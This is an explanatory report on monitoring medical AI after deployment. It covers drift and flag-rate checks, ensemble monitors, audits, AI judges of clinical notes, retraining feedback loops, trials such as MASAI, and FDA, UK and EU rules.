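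Half of the images in every batch showed a tumour. In a clinic that share would vary, which could by itself change the average confidence. A model can also be confident when it is wrong, and Zamzmi and colleagues note that some neural networks give overconfident predictions on data far from their training data. If a new scanner pushed every score towards 1, the confidence index would rise while the system flagged healthy people. A chart of the flag rate would reveal that failure, so it makes sense to monitor both the confidence index and the flag rate.

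### Five models that check a sixth

The confidence index describes a batch of cases, but a radiologist needs to know whether to trust the result for one patient. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a case-by-case monitor, built at Stanford, for AI that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five other models, each with a different design, read the same scan, and the monitor reports how many agree with the AI. The monitor needs only the AI's final answer, so it works with a commercial product.

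The researchers tested the monitor with an FDA-cleared system on 2,919 scans.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the AI | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The AI was right in 91% of the cases with full agreement and in 65% of the others. Agreement was highest for large bleeds and clearly normal brains, and lower for small bleeds and for things that resemble blood on a scan, such as calcium deposits or tumours.

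Fang and colleagues describe the 138 cases in which every model was wrong as a small share, about 4% of all scans, but they are also 23% of the AI's errors. The paper's breakdown seems to go by the AI's answer, since reading it that way reproduces the accuracy figures given elsewhere in the paper. If so, 117 of the 138 were bleeds that all six models missed. A reassuring message could do the most damage in these cases, because the radiologist would have less reason to look again.

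Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on how common bleeds are. The researchers chose three rates close to those among Stanford's emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients. The monitor warned radiologists about a "bleed" result if at most two of the five models agreed with it, and about a "no bleed" result only if none did. The gains below are relative improvements in accuracy, assuming that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags.

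| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" results: accuracy gain | "Bleed" results: false alarms | "No bleed" results: accuracy gain | "No bleed" results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The bottom row may be closest to everyday work. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, by Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, covers 332,809 head scans from 37 American radiology practices. About 4% of the scans were flagged positive. At a rate of 5%, the monitor would cause roughly 14 unnecessary second looks and correct about four missed bleeds per 1,000 scans that the AI had called clear. Fang and colleagues consider this a poor trade-off. A radiologist might reasonably disagree, since a missed brain bleed can kill and a second look takes minutes.

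Building the monitor also takes a lot of labelled data. Its five models learned from 18,370 scans, and the benefit of more data began to level off at around 10,000. The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) instead reports that this happened at about a quarter of the full set. It also reports differences in performance by gender, age and race. A hospital with 20 AI products would need 100 extra models, five for each product. A new scanner could cause these models to make the same errors as the products they check, so that agreement stayed high while accuracy fell.

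### False alarms and stated error rates

The people who watch the monitors can suffer from alarm fatigue too. Suppose a hospital has 40 AI systems and keeps 25 weekly charts on each, covering different inputs, sites and groups of patients. If nothing is wrong, 1,000 drift tests at the usual 5% level will produce about 50 false alarms a week. Control limits of three standard errors will reduce that to about three. But even with these limits, if a harmful change happens once every ten weeks and the charts always detect it, only about one alarm in 28 will be for a harmful change. The staff would probably start to ignore the alarms.

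*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace improvised checks with formal tests whose error rates they know in advance. These error rates are the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed and the chance of missing a change of a given size.

The false alarm rate of a rule-of-thumb threshold depends on the number of patients. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert when the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each band of scores in two periods, exceeds 0.25. With ten bands and only 50 patients in each period, chance alone would give an average index of roughly 0.36, so the alert would go off most of the time even if nothing had changed. With 1,000 patients in each period, chance would give about 0.02,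 and the same threshold would miss quite large changes.

Dolin and colleagues propose two stages. A drift test looks for any difference between old and new data. If it finds one, another test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance that the hospital has chosen:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the largest acceptable drop. If sensitivity was 90% and τ is 5 points, the test raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that sensitivity is now below 85%.

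One recommendation for hospitals with many monitors is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. If a hospital sets this at 10% and gets 20 alarms, about two will be false on average. This suits monitoring staff better than a fixed error rate per test because it directly reflects how much of their work is wasted.

A model that keeps learning from new patients can adapt quickly, but it needs a steady supply of correct answers, and its errors are harder to investigate because the model keeps changing. Bayesian methods estimate the probability that a change has occurred and when it happened, but they rely on prior assumptions that hospitals can seldom justify. Conformal methods measure how unusual new cases are, but they assume that the order of patients doesn't matter, which seasons and changes in treatment make untrue.

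Formal tests have a similar weakness. Dolin and colleagues assume that patients within each period are independent, but the varying mix of women in London shows how this assumption can fail. When it does, a test with a stated false-alarm rate of 5% may raise false alarms much more often.

More importantly, error control deals only with alarms that have no real change behind them. Hospitals change all the time, and with enough patients a drift test will detect trivial differences. Nearly all of the feature alarms in the chest X-ray experiment were real detections, so a stricter error rate would have removed few of them. At the 1% level, the test still gave an alarm in 90% of cases. The performance test does address harm, but it needs correct answers, usually from experts who review a sample of cases. Dolin and colleagues' case for stated error rates is persuasive, but a hospital with little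 money should probably pay for those reviews before more drift tests.

A hospital can reduce the load more simply by grouping alarms, since one software upgrade may trigger alarms on all 25 of a system's charts at once. It can also remove alarms from charts that nobody would act on and keep those charts for later investigations.

### Stanford's hospital-wide scheme

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, bases its monitoring of AI systems on what staff should do when something goes wrong. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three areas it covers. System integrity concerns whether the software is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes to other hospital software have affected it. Performance concerns whether it stays accurate as care changes, and impact concerns whether it still benefits clinicians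 and patients.

Each AI system gets a plan that lists what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. A plan for the invented chest X-ray system might include the following.

| Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays taken and scores returned | Daily | IT staff | Restore the connection and rerun missed cases |
| New software version in image headers | At the first image | Radiology lead | Have radiologists check every result until the threshold is confirmed |
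| Flag rate, compared with the radiologists' own | Weekly | Data scientist | Look for equipment changes, then have experts review a sample |
| Overrides by department | Monthly | Clinical lead | Talk to the staff and read some of the cases |
| Flagged patients who got a CT scan | Quarterly | AI committee | Fix the follow-up or retire the system |

Naming a person for each measure matters because an alarm is useless if everyone assumes someone else is dealing with it. It also limits false alarms, since a team that can't think of an action for that person to take has good reason to leave the measure out.

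The scheme needs people with the authority to switch a system off. Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that senior executives sit on the AI committees instead of waiting for reports. Stanford also employs data scientists and a chief data scientist. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is a problem for health systems with fewer resources, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success. A small hospital could still copy the first two rows of the table, which require no statistics.

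## Measuring accuracy and patient benefit after deployment

Drift alarms and flag-rate charts can show that something has changed, but not whether the AI's answers are right or whether patients are better off. To measure accuracy, a hospital needs a reference standard for at least some cases. To measure benefit, it also needs to know how similar patients fare without the AI.

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
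|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | The AI scores live cases, but clinicians don't see the results | Local accuracy, number of alerts, technical failures | How clinicians would respond |
| Sampled audit | Experts review a random sample of cases that the deployed system has handled | Accuracy in routine use | Whether care has improved |
| Staged rollout | Sites start using the AI at different times, ideally in random order | Effect on care and outcomes, if the sites are otherwise comparable | Effects that a few sites can't reveal |
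| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the AI | Effect on care and outcomes | Whether the result holds elsewhere or for the next version |

### From silent mode to monitored use

Silent mode tests the AI on a hospital's own equipment, network and patients without wrong answers harming anyone. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for checking accuracy in different patient groups and estimating how many alerts staff would get. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no clear guidelines for silent trials and wide differences in how researchers ran them and what they measured.

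*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian project that installed software at six hospitals. The software fetches new scans from the hospital's archive, runs AI models on the hospital's own computers and shows the results in a viewer that clinicians already know. One of the models, CathEF, uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps. CathEF first ran in silent mode, then clinicians could see its results, and now the hospital monitors its use.

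In 207 patients at two heart centres, CathEF had an AUC of 0.84 for detecting reduced pumping. It did worse when the reference standard, an ultrasound scan of the heart, came more than two days later. The heart may have changed in the meantime, which could explain some of the apparent errors.

Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the Montreal Heart Institute's three models received 607 jobs and completed 515 (85%). The other 92 failed because the file contained no suitable video of the arteries. A retrospective study would probably have removed these files beforehand. The team also found that the same model could give different results with different versions of a standard software library. It now supplies ten test cases with each model so a hospital can check that the results match before using the model.

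Clinicians at the institute could rate any result. Over 13 weeks they gave 638 ratings, of which 78% were positive. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the model had missed something clinically relevant. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports. The true approval rate could be anywhere from 12%, if clinicians would have disliked every unrated report, to 97%, if they would have liked them all. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged cases and at those where they disagree with the model, so the ratings are a biased measure of accuracy. The ratings are still useful for finding faults to fix.

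Only two of the six hospitals use the platform on live patients, and the project has not measured whether patients benefit.

### Google's audit in India

A random sample avoids the bias in voluntary ratings. The best example is an audit of Google's retinal screening system, the same one that rejected many images in Thai clinics. Aravind Eye Hospitals has used the system to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on the audit, which drew about 400 images at random each quarter from all sites using the system. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 in the United States, graded each image.

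The published results cover one image from each of 4,537 Aravind patients, from January 2019 to July 2023. These patients were fewer than 1% of the people screened. For severe retinopathy or worse, sensitivity was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and specificity was 96.4%.

These figures apply only to gradable images. The AI classified 20.9% of the images as ungradable and the graders 13.1%, so the AI rejected at least 351 images that the graders could read. Among people over 60, it rejected about a third.

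The graders found 146 severe cases, and the AI rated four of them as only moderate. If it had graded all 146, its sensitivity would be 97.3%. The reported sensitivity is 97.0%, which fits a total of about 134, so the AI probably called the other 12 ungradable. If those 12 count as missed, sensitivity falls to 89%.

For patients, the referral rules matter more than the exact grade. Anyone with moderate disease or an ungradable image was referred, so all 146 people with severe disease should have been told to see a specialist. This is reassuring, but 146 cases are too few to rule out a small problem. About 2% of severe cases could still be left without a referral, or roughly 450 of the 22,200 people with severe disease whom Brant and colleagues estimate the programme has referred.

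The audit has other weaknesses. It included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, and leaving out the difficult ones probably makes the AI look more accurate. The graders also saw only the photographs that the AI saw. Many of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, which developed the system. An outside body could remove most of the concern about this conflict of interest by drawing the sample and keeping the correct answers.

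The sample is also too small to reveal a sudden drop in accuracy quickly. It contained about eight severe cases per quarter. If sensitivity had suddenly fallen from 97% to 80%, the chance of seeing at least two missed cases in the next quarter would have been only about 50%. The 146 cases were spread over 45 sites, or about three per site, so a problem at one clinic could easily go unnoticed. Even so, Brant and colleagues believe this is the first large report of its kind for an approved AI device in eye care, and other companies should copy it.

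### What certainty costs

The number of diseased cases needed to estimate sensitivity follows from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 138. If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a programme has to screen about 17,000 women to include 138 with cancer.

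| Margin of error | Cancers needed | Women screened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 4,300 |
| 5 points | 138 | 17,000 |
| 3 points | 384 | 48,000 |
| 2 points | 864 | 108,000 |

Detecting a change in sensitivity takes more cases than estimating sensitivity at a single point in time. A programme needs about 320 cancers, which means screening about 40,000 women, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%.

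The programme then has to wait two or three years to estimate sensitivity, because some cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed will appear only during that time. Leaving them out makes sensitivity look too high.

Checking only the women whom the AI flagged is much cheaper, but it gives the positive predictive value without the sensitivity. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 800 of whom have cancer, and the AI flags 10,000, including 720 with cancer. The 80 missed cancers are among the 90,000 unflagged women. If experts reviewed a random sample of 5,000 mammograms from this group, the sample would be expected to include only four or five of the cancers, and the experts might not see all of them on the images. A programme can improve its chances of finding missed cancers by sampling more heavily from scores just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct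 for the uneven sampling.

Audits of common diseases require smaller samples. In the Indian audit, 3.7% of gradable images showed severe retinopathy, so about 4,300 images were enough to find 138 cases.

### AI judges of clinical text

Expert review takes even more time when the AI writes text. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. If 1% of notes contain a dangerous error, clinicians would have to read about 1,500 notes to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. At five minutes per note, this would take more than 120 hours.

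Developers use AI judges, language models that grade another system's output against written criteria. A judge can read every note, but it doesn't detect all kinds of errors equally well. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs that were good at detecting added or altered facts but did little better than chance at detecting missing ones. A judge may well pass a note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

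A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 notes, and on the other 10 the judge passes five unsafe notes and rejects five safe ones. If 50 of the 100 notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none. The second case is more realistic because dangerous errors are usually rare.

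Judges' verdicts also depend on their instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

After deployment, the system that writes the notes and the judge that scores them can both change, so a shift in the scores could come from either. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled, while clinicians review a random sample of new notes.

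| Judge's scores on the fixed notes | Errors clinicians find in new notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | No change | The judge has changed |
| No change | More | The writing system or the patients have changed |
| Changed | More | Both have changed |

If clinicians find more errors while the judge's scores for new notes stay the same, the judge is missing the new errors. The random sample has to include notes that the judge passed, and clinicians shouldn't see its verdict before they review a note. In one mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Clinicians also make mistakes without AI influence. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and human staff.

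Relying on an AI judge becomes riskier when developers use its scores to choose between versions. If they try 50 sets of instructions and keep the one with the highest score, they may be selecting for errors the judge misses. One set of instructions cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that clinicians who had no part in the selection should compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. This seems right, so judges can reduce the need for expert review but not remove it.

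### When treatment hides success

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, even perfect records of what happened to patients can give a misleading measure of its accuracy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If a doctor responds to the warning with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never falls, an ordinary evaluation would count the warning as a false alarm.

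Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to die. Without the model, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would die. The table compares silent mode with two ways doctors might respond to the flags.

| | Silent mode | Doctors treat flagged patients and prevent half the deaths | Doctors give up on some flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
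| Deaths among the 900 others | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 86% |

The model's measured accuracy falls if its use prevents 20 deaths and rises if its use causes 20 more. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses the harmful case and finds that a decline in a model's ability to rank patients after deployment can be a sign of benefit. A hospital that switched off every model with falling accuracy might therefore switch off the ones that help patients most.

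The problem mainly affects predictions of future events. A mammogram either shows a cancer or doesn't, whatever the radiologist does next.

### Retraining on treated patients

The usual remedy for falling accuracy, retraining the model on recent data, can make this problem worse. In the example, the hospital's records now show that 20% of patients with the dangerous pattern die, although 40% would die without extra treatment. A model retrained on these records estimates the next such patient's risk at 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, no alert appears, and the patient may not get the treatment that had lowered the risk.

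Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would be "victims of their own success", and Liley and colleagues showed in 2021 that updating a model after clinicians have acted on its predictions introduces bias.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), at Mount Sinai in New York, used a simulation to try to measure how much using a model reduces its validity. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, they divided intensive care records from a Boston hospital into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death, then simulated its use in the next by changing some recorded deaths to survivals, as if an alert had saved the patient, and retrained it. They set the threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%.

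When 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, retraining the model once cut its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 for every 100 patients who survived. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

This effect is surprisingly large for so few changed records, and the prevented deaths may not explain all of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly called low-risk came to harm through neglect. Because the threshold has to catch 90% of deaths, deaths among patients who look healthy would lower it. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct alerts worked and to 0.41 when 50% did, so preventing ten times as many deaths increased the drop by only about half. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but the size of the effect in a real hospital is uncertain.

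A successful model can also make patient records less reliable for training other models. In a second simulation, a model that prevented kidney injury also prevented some of the deaths that would have followed. When 5% of the kidney alerts worked, a new model for predicting death, trained on those records, had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63.

### Remedies that use existing records

Vaid and colleagues mainly recommend recording whether clinicians acted on each prediction. Developers could then give the model this information or leave treated patients out of the training data. In the simulations, neither approach fully repaired the damage. Models tended to rely too much on the extra information, and leaving out treated patients removed many of the sickest, whom a model most needs to learn from.

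Another approach is to adjust for each patient's chance of treatment. If only one in five patients at a given risk level went untreated, the analysis counts each untreated patient five times. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that standard accuracy measures are biased without such an adjustment. But the chance of treatment is hard to estimate, because it changes as clinicians come to trust the model more or less.

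Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid estimating it by monitoring only untreated patients and comparing those with the same predicted risk. Suppose 20% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. If that share rises to 30%, the model is now underestimating risk, regardless of how many other patients clinicians treated.

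The method works if treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded information. It can also work if doctors consistently act on things the record leaves out. For example, if they always pick out the sicker patients for treatment, the untreated group's event rate might be 12% instead of 20%, but a later rise to 18% would still be a warning. If doctors' habits change at the same time as the model's accuracy, the method can't separate the two effects. It also takes longer to detect a problem if doctors treat almost everyone at high risk, because few untreated patients remain.

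Feng and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm when the model was left fixed, but a continually retrained version remained well calibrated, so retraining isn't always harmful. The method is probably the most practical of the remedies for a hospital with good treatment records, but it only detects a problem and doesn't provide clean data for fixing it.

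### Withholding scores from some patients

A hospital can collect data that the model's score has not influenced by withholding the score from a group of patients, called a hold-out set. These patients can still get every treatment, and the hospital retrains the model only on their data. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes this approach and argues that untreated patients outside the hold-out set are not an adequate substitute, since doctors saw their scores and chose not to treat them.

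The difficulty is ethical. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of choosing the patients:

- Random selection of individuals gives the most representative data, but patients don't consent, and two people in the same waiting room may get different care.
- Random selection of whole hospitals or districts means that everyone in one place gets the same care, but care then depends on where people live. The chosen places may also be unusual.
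- Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other people, so the retrained model may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer.

The paper argues that a hold-out set could be justified for SPARRA, a Scottish model that gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. The harm from not having a score is small and slow, and doctors have plenty of other information. The paper calls a hold-out set for a sepsis alert a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent, because a patient could die within hours.

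Their objection is convincing if the alert works. But the original Epic model gave Michigan's clinicians no useful warning before they suspected sepsis themselves, and patients would lose little if a hospital withheld an alert like that. Chislett and colleagues accept that a model's benefit may be uncertain when a hospital first introduces it. That is the best time to withhold it from a random group of patients, because the hospital can use that group to test whether the model helps and later use the group's data for retraining.

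### Staged rollout

A health service that can't install an AI system everywhere at once can measure the system's effect during the rollout. Suppose 12 clinics get the system, three each quarter, in random order. In the second quarter, six clinics have the AI and six don't. A bad flu season or a new treatment guideline affects both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the AI. This is called a stepped-wedge trial, and researchers in Wales used one to study a model that predicts emergency admissions. All the clinics eventually get the system, which makes the design easier to accept than one with a permanent control group.

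The design is much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, such as the Polish colonoscopy study. But with only 12 clinics, one unusually good or bad clinic can distort the result. If the supplier updates the software halfway through, the later clinics are testing a different product.

If the AI is already in use everywhere, a hospital can compare outcomes for patients just above and just below the alert threshold. With a threshold of 50, patients who score 49 and 51 should be almost equally ill, but only those who score 51 trigger an alert. A jump in outcomes at the threshold is good evidence that the alert has an effect. Poursoltan and colleagues include this method, regression discontinuity, among the options when randomisation isn't possible. It doesn't measure the alert's effect on patients who score 90, who may benefit most or may be so obviously ill that the alert makes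 no difference.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test of AI in breast screening is MASAI, the Swedish trial of Transpara. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software selected which mammograms got a second reader and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because assignment was random, the result doesn't depend on adjusting for radiologists' choices, unlike PRAIM's.

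| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main question was whether AI increased interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval was an 18% increase, so the AI narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", reports 12% fewer interval cancers without mentioning this uncertainty. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of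 confirming it.

The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The benefit to patients is less clear. The sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those does not help the women who have them. Longer follow-up could help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, since cancers found early should be missing from later screening rounds.

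MASAI is still very good evidence that a screening programme can use this AI safely and with fewer radiologists. Strictly speaking, the evidence applies only to Transpara 1.7, the older of the two versions that Larsen and colleagues compared.

### Three devices in 1,357

Trials that measure how patients fare are rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Twelve had results in a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

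The true number is probably higher. The researchers found trials mainly from the registration numbers on the FDA's summary page for each device, but they couldn't open some of the summaries in full. A summary written when a device is authorised also can't list trials that start later. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, by device and company name too, but a paper may describe a product without naming it. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, an earlier review by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86 randomised trials of clinical AI, although many of those systems may not be FDA-authorised.

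The definition of a patient outcome is also strict, excluding diagnostic accuracy and, in most cases, time saved. This seems too demanding for software that only measures an organ or sharpens an image, since nobody would expect a separate trial of its effect on deaths. The study also made no comparison with ordinary medical devices, many of which reach the market without such trials too.

The conclusion would hold even if the search had missed nine out of ten devices with a patient-outcome trial, because the share would still be about 2%.

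Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that, after a device is authorised, developers run trials of at least 2,000 patients across several hospitals. That is about enough patients to detect a fall in the death rate from 20% to 15% among the very sick. It would be far too few for breast screening, where it remained unclear whether AI reduces interval cancers even after the MASAI trial of 106,000 women.

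## Who must monitor: rules and reporting since 2019

Hospitals, companies and researchers voluntarily did most of the monitoring, audits and trials described so far. Legislators wrote medical device law for products such as hip implants, which stay the same after sale. A regulator could examine an implant once, approve it, and then wait for reports of harm. An AI system can change after approval, and so can the equipment that supplies its data.

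Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US each spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from the approval process into real-world use. He expects patients to benefit only if authorities enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it. The Aberdeen screening programme is a good test of the rules because one company's upgrade to its X-ray machines made the threshold of another company's AI invalid, although neither product was faulty on its own.

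### Pre-approved updates in the United States

In 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate software that changes after approval. The action plan that followed in January 2021 made monitoring real-world performance one of its five priorities, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*. The main result so far is the predetermined change control plan, for which the agency issued final guidance in December 2024.

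A company submits this plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks. If the FDA agrees, the company can later make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed tests, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Accelerating Adoption of Digital Health Technologies by Use of Real-World Evidence*.

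For example, the maker of a mammography AI could propose to set a new threshold for each new version of the X-ray software, and to release that threshold only if sensitivity stays above 85% in a test with at least 150 cancers. In Aberdeen, two new thresholds restored most of the AI's usefulness, so such a plan could speed up the repair. But the plan wouldn't reveal that the old threshold had failed, because it covers only changes the company makes to its own product.

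The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device after it is sold, under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has said that the agency can't oversee AI after sale without help from the private sector.

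In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked what hospitals and companies measure, where they get their data, what prompts them to investigate, and how users' habits affect a device over time. The agency acknowledged that developers test many AI devices mainly on stored data, and that such tests can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It also said that the request set no policy. Seven years after the first discussion paper, the US still has no general rule requiring makers to measure an AI device's accuracy in use.

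### The ECRI contract

The FDA has since hired ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices and investigates safety problems. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026 at a conference in Las Vegas. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure AI devices over time, but he gave no timetable or contract value. In a statement on 3 December, ECRI (2026) said the contract was for monitoring the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices.

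*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will form an advisory group of hospitals, analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months start after recruitment ends, the first full results will arrive in spring 2028 at the earliest.

Yesil describes a nationwide, real-time system, which sounds more ambitious than the one Schabacker announced. Schabacker's version is easier to believe, because the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and ECRI is still looking for hospitals.

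Whether the scheme would catch a failed threshold depends on how it divides the data. Suppose 20 hospitals of equal size use the same mammography AI, which normally flags 5% of women, and an X-ray upgrade at one hospital raises that hospital's rate to 15%. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%, which is easy to miss. A dashboard that showed the rate separately for each hospital and each version of the X-ray software would make the jump obvious.

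### Registers and guidance in the UK

Since June 2025, British manufacturers have had to run a surveillance system in proportion to a device's risk, and to monitor the device's performance and analyse users' feedback throughout its life. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, also dates these rules to June. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) instead gives October 2024, which is when separate rules on medical radiation began. The UK regulator plans to introduce new approval rules in June 2027.

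The radiation rules require hospitals to keep a register of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with radiation. For each product, they must record the company, the brand, the current version, and the years when the product was first installed and when the current version was installed. In Aberdeen, the register would have listed the AI and its version correctly throughout, but it would not have shown the upgrade, because the software that changed was on the X-ray machines.

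The college's guidance goes further than the law. The college tells departments to put one person in charge of monitoring, audit the AI's results regularly, track how often it disagrees with staff, and compare its performance across scanners and image-processing software. It also tells them to watch more closely after any change to the AI or the imaging equipment. A department that did all this would probably catch a failed threshold within weeks.

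The guidance uses the Aberdeen upgrade as a case study but describes it as if a clinical team had noticed the problem while using the AI. Researchers actually found it by running the AI on stored mammograms, so the best-known failure of this kind is not evidence that routine monitoring works.

Another example in the guidance is an update to the AI itself, in software that measures lung nodules on CT scans. An internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up.

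The college leaves departments to decide how often to audit, how many cases to include, and when to act. It suggests that a rise in disagreement over collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a review. If a department audits only 100 cases each time, that is a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be due to chance.

### Which European date applies to medical devices

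EU device law requires manufacturers to have a surveillance plan and to report serious incidents and any significant rise in less serious ones. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These cover data quality, automatic logging of events, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale.

The EU AI Act classes most medical AI as high-risk because device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Industry groups asked for medical devices to follow device law alone, but the law firm Taylor Wessing reports that EU negotiators rejected this in May 2026. Manufacturers will have to comply with both laws, although the European Commission can remove overlapping duties.

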